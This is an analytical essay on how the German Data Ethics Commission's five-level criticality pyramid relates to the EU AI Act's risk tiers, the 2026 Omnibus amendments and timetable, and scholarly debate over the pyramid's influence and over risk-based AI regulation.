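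Level 5 of the pyramid was an open category of bans, whereas Article 5 of the Act is a closed list that only the legislator can extend. Wendehorst objected that the draft prohibited manipulation only if it caused physical or psychological harm, and social scoring only by public authorities. The final Act also covers other significant harm from manipulation and bans social scoring by companies as well. The list omits Kelber's example for Level 5, killing by autonomous weapons, because the Act does not apply to military AI. The Act also does not follow the Data Ethics Commission's recommendation to restrict algorithmic systems in the courts to peripheral tasks. It allows AI that helps judges interpret the law, but classifies it as high-risk.

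### Pricing and credit scoring under both schemes

The Opinion's example for Level 2 was an online shop with dynamic but non-personalised prices. The shop might have had to publish a risk assessment, which could have revealed that customers in minority districts were paying more. Under the Act, the shop's duties depend first on how the pricing rules are made. If employees wrote them by hand, the Act probably does not apply. If the software learned them from sales data, it is an AI system in the lowest tier, and the shop only has to support its staff's AI literacy, as all providers and deployers must. Since the 2026 amendments, the new Article 4a has allowed the shop, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for illegal discrimination, but it expressly does not oblige the shop to do so.

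The two schemes differ most on personalised prices. Kelber placed them on Level 3, where a seller might need an authority's approval. Annex III of the AI Act does not include personalised pricing in retail, so a system that charges a shop's customer more because of her browsing history stays in the lowest tier unless it uses a prohibited practice. The European Commission could not easily add such pricing to Annex III, because ordinary retail is not one of the annex's eight areas. A separate EU consumer rule requires online traders to tell customers when they have personalised a price automatically.

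Under the AI Act, a system that sets an individual's price for life or health insurance is high-risk, and the insurer must carry out the fundamental rights assessment. EU lawmakers therefore met part of the vzbv's 2020 demand on insurance, but not its demand on e-commerce.

Both schemes treat credit scoring as serious, but for different reasons. Kelber placed it on Level 4 if the company had massive market power. The 2021 draft of the Act also took size into account by exempting small providers that built a scoring system for their own use. The final Act dropped this exemption and treats any AI system that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect financial fraud. A small savings bank may therefore face stricter rules than under the German scheme. A dominant scoring company faces looser rules than under that scheme, because it can assess its own system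 and doesn't have to publish the weights in its formula or give supervisors a live interface.

### General-purpose AI models

Both schemes grade uses, but a general-purpose AI model has many. The same language model can answer questions about opening hours, draft a refusal letter and rank job applicants. The German scale could assign a separate level to each of these applications but not to the model itself, and the Act's four tiers have the same problem. If the legislator treated every such model as high-risk because someone might use it for recruitment, a harmless spelling aid would face the same requirements as recruitment software. If it regulated only the finished applications, a small firm that built recruitment software on another company's model would be responsible for training data it had never seen.

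The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose AI models. The Council and the European Parliament added a separate chapter on them during the negotiations. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) states that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

This second scale has two steps. Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce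 the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The two scales apply side by side. If a bank builds a credit scorer on a language model, the model's provider follows the chapter on models, and the scorer is a high-risk system because of its use. Supervision does not always follow this division. Recital 31 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive competence, with exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model.

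### The Act in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to apply once enough standards and other support were available, or by a final deadline at the latest, but the legislators chose fixed dates. The European Parliament adopted the changes on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and they entered into force on 27 July. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only one of the standards had appeared by October.

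The current timetable, including the later dates given by the think tank FPF (2026), is:

- **2 February 2025:** the original bans
- **2 August 2025:** rules for general-purpose AI models
- **2 August 2026:** most other rules, including transparency duties
- **2 December 2026:** two new bans, and marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August
- **2 December 2027:** high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, originally due in August 2026
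- **2 August 2028:** high-risk rules for products under Annex I, originally due in August 2027
- **2 August 2030:** compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities
- **31 December 2030:** compliance by AI components of certain large EU databases and IT systems

The new bans concern AI that produces sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it designed its system to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An image generator with adequate safeguards remains legal, so the rule is close to what the Data Ethics Commission called a partial ban.

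The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the EU's machinery law, and it may limit the Act's duties for other products if the laws covering them already protect people equally well. This shifts some of the regulation from the AI Act to sectoral laws. The Data Ethics Commission had wanted both, with sectoral laws adding detail to the general rules.

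The four tiers and the method of sorting remain. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only delayed its excessive demands on high-risk systems without dealing with them. This is largely true of Annex III, whose requirements are much the same but start 16 months later, and less true of machinery and the new bans.

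The delay could permanently exempt some systems. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules generally do not cover a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a credit scorer before 2 December 2027 can therefore keep selling it to banks without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same.

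## How later accounts judge the pyramid's influence

### Accounts that credit the German scheme

In early 2024, shortly before the European Parliament voted on the AI Act, researchers at the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble traced the pyramid used to explain the Act to a slide that the European Commission designed in 2021 (*Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, 2024). They knew of no official publication of the slide, but officials had shown it in workshops. The slide shows the draft Act's four tiers in green, yellow, orange and red, from the base up. The researchers found its logic closely aligned with the Data Ethics Commission's proposal, since both use one overarching model to decide how critical a system is.

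The researchers found a resemblance, but they cite no document or interview to show that the slide's designer had the German figure in mind. They also make the two schemes sound more alike than they were by describing the slide in the Opinion's vocabulary. They write of the "criticality" of "algorithmic systems", where the European Commission wrote of AI and risk.

The one difference they see is that the German figure showed only criticality, while the European Commission's slide also showed quantity. Companies could see from the slide's wide base that most AI would escape new rules, which was a useful message when critics feared over-regulation. But the Data Ethics Commission had said the same about its own scheme. In 2021 slides on the criticality pyramid, Wendehorst wrote that most algorithmic systems need no regulation, and Kelber had made the point in 2019.

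Wendehorst went beyond noting a resemblance and wrote on her closing slide that many of the Data Ethics Commission's points "have been taken into account" and are generally reflected in the draft Act. Her examples are the structure of the regulation, the broad notion of AI, the risk-based approach and the choice of supervisory authorities. A draft could reflect the Commission's points by coincidence, but taking them into account requires somebody to have read them, and the slides give no evidence that anybody did. As co-chair of the Commission, Wendehorst knew its Opinion as well as anyone, but she also had a reason to see its influence on the draft. Her warning that the similar pyramid hides important differences is more persuasive because it runs against that interest.

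The consumer federation vzbv, which belonged to the Data Ethics Commission, published scorecards on ten of the topics in the Opinion. Its *Evaluierung* (2020), which appeared ten weeks after the White Paper, rated two topics as partly implemented: data portability and the duty to document and log how systems work. It rated three as not implemented at all: individual explanations, published risk assessments and the national centre of competence. It rated the other five as "hardly" implemented. Graded regulation was one of these five, because the White Paper had only two classes, recognised too few kinds of harm and confined most of its rules to certain sectors.

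The draft Act had been published by the time of vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021). The federation now acknowledged that the draft had a graded system with several classes, but considered the system unbalanced and full of gaps. It wanted more bans and a longer high-risk list, and objected to the omission of systems that can do serious financial harm, such as the "lie detectors" that some insurers use. It welcomed the duties on documentation and training data. Overall, it still judged that both the European Commission and the German government fell well short of the Opinion.

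Such a scorecard measures whether a recommendation became policy, but someone else may have made the same recommendation. The federation had also helped write the proposals it was scoring, and it wanted strict rules, so it had little reason to be generous. The scorecards still help date the change in the European Commission's plan from two classes in the spring of 2020 to four a year later. If the Opinion contributed to the finer grading, it did so after the White Paper, although the European Commission already knew of the five levels when it wrote that paper.

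The German government was the most obvious route for the pyramid to influence the Act, but vzbv was not impressed by its efforts. vzbv welcomed the request for finer grading in the government's reply to the White Paper. But it saw no determined attempt to widen the Act's scope, and urged the government to press the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations more firmly in Brussels.

### Accounts that leave it out

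The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, tell the history of the law without mentioning the Data Ethics Commission. They start with the EU's AI strategy of 2018 and give a central place to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of 52 people, about half of them from industry, that the European Commission convened to write voluntary ethics guidelines. The group published the guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations calling for new legal safeguards in June. A few weeks later, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI. Smuha and Yeung write that "we will never know" whether the group was a catalyst for this promise.

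Yeung belonged to the Expert Group, and Smuha coordinated its work until July 2019. Their account begins with that group, much as Wendehorst and vzbv measured the draft against the report they had worked on. Smuha and Yeung's omission of the Opinion suggests that two well-placed observers did not consider it essential to the law's history. It does not prove that the Opinion had no effect, since a short history of an EU law can easily leave out a national report.

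*Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, a conference volume from Trier edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), includes a chapter by Irina Orssich, who coordinated AI policy at the European Commission and took part in the legislative process. Her chapter does not mention the Data Ethics Commission, but it is a three-page summary of the Act's contents and does not explain where the four tiers came from. The only outside influence she names is the international discussion on general-purpose AI models, for example in the G7. The omission is therefore very weak evidence that the Data Ethics Commission's Opinion did not influence the Act.

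The other is Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin. Her section on the documents that preceded the draft covers the Expert Group and the White Paper but not the Opinion. She sent the Expert Group's chair a two-page list of advice and responded to the public consultations. She recalls that Michael Schönstein, who worked on German AI policy, took her papers to the negotiations, and that "Germany basically backed my recommendations".

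That is one participant's memory of her own success, and it needs the same caution as Wendehorst's claim. But it weakens the inference that an idea the EU got from the German government must have come from the Data Ethics Commission, because the government took advice from several people.

### The picture

The Opinion might have supplied the EU with the image of a pyramid, the principle of grading rules by risk, or the legal mechanisms for applying that principle. It is plausible that the European Commission borrowed the image, since it cited the five levels in February 2020 and its 2021 slide had a similar shape and similar colours. However, a pyramid is an obvious way to show a few serious cases above many harmless ones, and traffic-light colours are an obvious way to mark danger. Nobody has produced a draft of the slide or a statement from its designer that would confirm the borrowing.

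The number of tiers does not help in judging the pyramid's influence. The slide had four layers and the German figure had five. Smuha and Yeung count five tiers in the final Act, and the Grenoble researchers drew five layers in their updated pyramid. In both cases the additional tier is for general-purpose AI models, which the German scheme did not include.

The Grenoble researchers had trouble placing general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" in the pyramid. Some of their colleagues wanted these models above high-risk systems, because a failure could spread through a whole society. The researchers put them below, arguing that such harm might never occur and that their providers face lighter duties, with no conformity assessment before release. They then had to make the layer very thin, because a full-sized one would have suggested that these models outnumbered high-risk systems. At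 the time, probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded the Act's computing threshold.

Even if borrowing were proven, it would explain little about the law. In his chapter of the Trier volume, the Oslo law professor Tobias Mahler writes that the pyramid is important for explaining policy but only partly matches the Act's legal structure. He finds just two categories in the Act that are primarily based on risk: high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk.

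### The principle of graded rules

The European Commission already knew of the idea of risk-based rules before the Opinion was published. Four months earlier, its own Expert Group had recommended "a risk-based approach to AI policy-making" that would consider harm to individuals and to society. According to Smuha and Yeung, the group also wanted precautionary measures for applications with "unacceptable" risks. The European Commission later used the same word for the top layer in its slide.

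Data protection law offered another precedent. Article 24 of the GDPR requires organisations to match their safeguards to the likelihood and severity of the risks to people, the same two measures that make up criticality. The GDPR has no fixed tiers, however, so it could have inspired the idea of proportionate duties but not the division into risk classes. Mahler cites Giovanni De Gregorio and Pietro Dunn, who call the GDPR's approach bottom-up, because each organisation judges its own risks, and the AI Act's top-down, because the legislator has sorted the systems. The German scheme lies between the two, because the law would set the levels but each application would be assessed separately.

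The Data Ethics Commission's Opinion could have added a set of levels. It described five and attached measures to each, whereas Smuha and Yeung report no such set among the Expert Group's recommendations. The White Paper followed neither body closely and, as Smuha and Yeung point out, ignored the Expert Group's advice on unacceptable harm. The additional tiers came after the consultation, in which the German government and vzbv had both asked for finer grading.

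This sequence is consistent with the Opinion having some influence through the people who responded to the White Paper. It is equally consistent with the European Commission returning to its own Expert Group's advice, at least on the banned practices. Both explanations may be true, and the available accounts do not show how much each contributed. The accounts do rule out the Opinion as the sole origin of the principle.

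### The legal machinery

The Opinion's claim is weakest here because the Act's system of standards and conformity checks has a well-documented source in EU product safety law. Since 1985, under the New Approach, EU legislators have written only the essential safety requirements for many products and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. Manufacturers usually check their own products, declare that they conform and attach the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. Only certain sensitive products need checks by independent "notified bodies". The EU revised this system in 2008.

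The European Commission's White Paper proposed checking high-risk AI in a similar way, and the draft and final Act kept the plan. Conformity assessment, harmonised standards, notified bodies and the CE mark all come from product law. Commentators accept this origin even when they disagree about the result. Bryson calls the Act "beautifully boring" because it mostly confirms that product law applies to software. Smuha and Yeung think that relying on product law leaves companies to supervise themselves.

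The content of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems more likely came from the Expert Group than from the Opinion. The group's guidelines of April 2019 listed seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency, and Smuha and Yeung describe the Act's requirements as similar to these. The Data Ethics Commission wanted many of the same things, such as documentation and quality safeguards, but it published its Opinion half a year later.

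Some later additions to the Act brought it closer to the Opinion, such as the requirement that public bodies and some companies assess AI's impact on fundamental rights. Smuha and Yeung credit the European Parliament with this requirement, which the Expert Group had already proposed in 2019. But legislators never made it a general rule that an authority must approve high-risk AI.

This choice may affect safety. Smuha and Yeung cite Derek Larson and Sara Jordan's comparison of toy recalls. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent tests. However, recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for dangerous toys.

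An outside check can also fail. A German notified body certified the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP had chosen a procedure in which the auditors examined its quality management and did not have to inspect the implants. Approval at Level 3 of the German pyramid could have failed in the same way if the authority had read an operator's paperwork without testing the system.

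### Whether the Act's tiers measure risk

Some critics doubt that the Act adopted the principle of graded rules at all. Mahler argues that the risk levels are more a narrative device than a consistent method. He says lawmakers combined several strategies that treat risk differently. Lawmakers, authorities and companies also each interpret the term differently, he argues, and he calls the outcome a "risk-regulatory cacophony".

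Mahler also reviews earlier objections. Lilian Edwards argued in 2022 that the draft's categories did not rest on criteria that outsiders could review and were better understood as political compromises. Martin Ebers wrote in 2024 that the Act is not "truly risk-based", partly because it does not weigh the benefits of AI against its harms.

The German assessment would have partly met Edwards's objection. The Data Ethics Commission published its criteria, so a critic could have asked why software that ranks job applicants belonged on one level and not another. But the commission did not set weights or thresholds for the criteria. Legislators would still have had to negotiate those, so the political compromise would have been over the borders between levels instead of the list of uses.

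The German scheme does no better than the Act on Ebers's point, and arguably does worse, because its published criteria omit benefits. The Act requires the European Commission to at least consider benefits when it changes the list of high-risk uses.

The German approach has a clearer advantage on the gaps that critics see in the Act. Smuha and Yeung argue that a list will always include some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones, and that the Act defines risk too narrowly, in terms of health, safety and fundamental rights. The German assessment would not have depended on a list, and its criteria also covered financial loss and harm to society as a whole, but companies would have been less certain of their duties.

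A deeper objection applies to both schemes. Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone can measure a risk to fundamental rights the way engineers measure a chemical hazard. Whether a system violates a right depends on the situation and on legal argument about what a democratic society may justify. Yet the rules of CENELEC, a European standards body, demand "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". The Data Ethics Commission did not ask for measurements of this kind, so an assessor could have given a reasoned judgment. But its scheme still depended on someone estimating how likely and how severe a violation would be.

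Who estimates a system's risk may matter as much as how they do it. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", although other people will bear it. On Levels 3 and 4 of the German scheme, a public authority could have made or reviewed this judgment before anyone used the system. But if operators could classify their own systems, they might have avoided the authority's involvement by choosing Level 2.

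Margot Kaminski's 2023 article, which Mahler also discusses, focuses on the duties rather than the tiers. She regards the obligation to assess and reduce risks before deployment as the core of AI regulation, and objects that reliance on self-assessment crowds out individual rights and ways to seek redress. The Data Ethics Commission had wanted both kinds of protection. Wendehorst's slides list risk assessments and audits, but also duties to explain decisions and a right for competitors and consumer organisations to go to court. Under these proposals, a rejected loan applicant would not have had to rely entirely on the bank or its software supplier to find an error.
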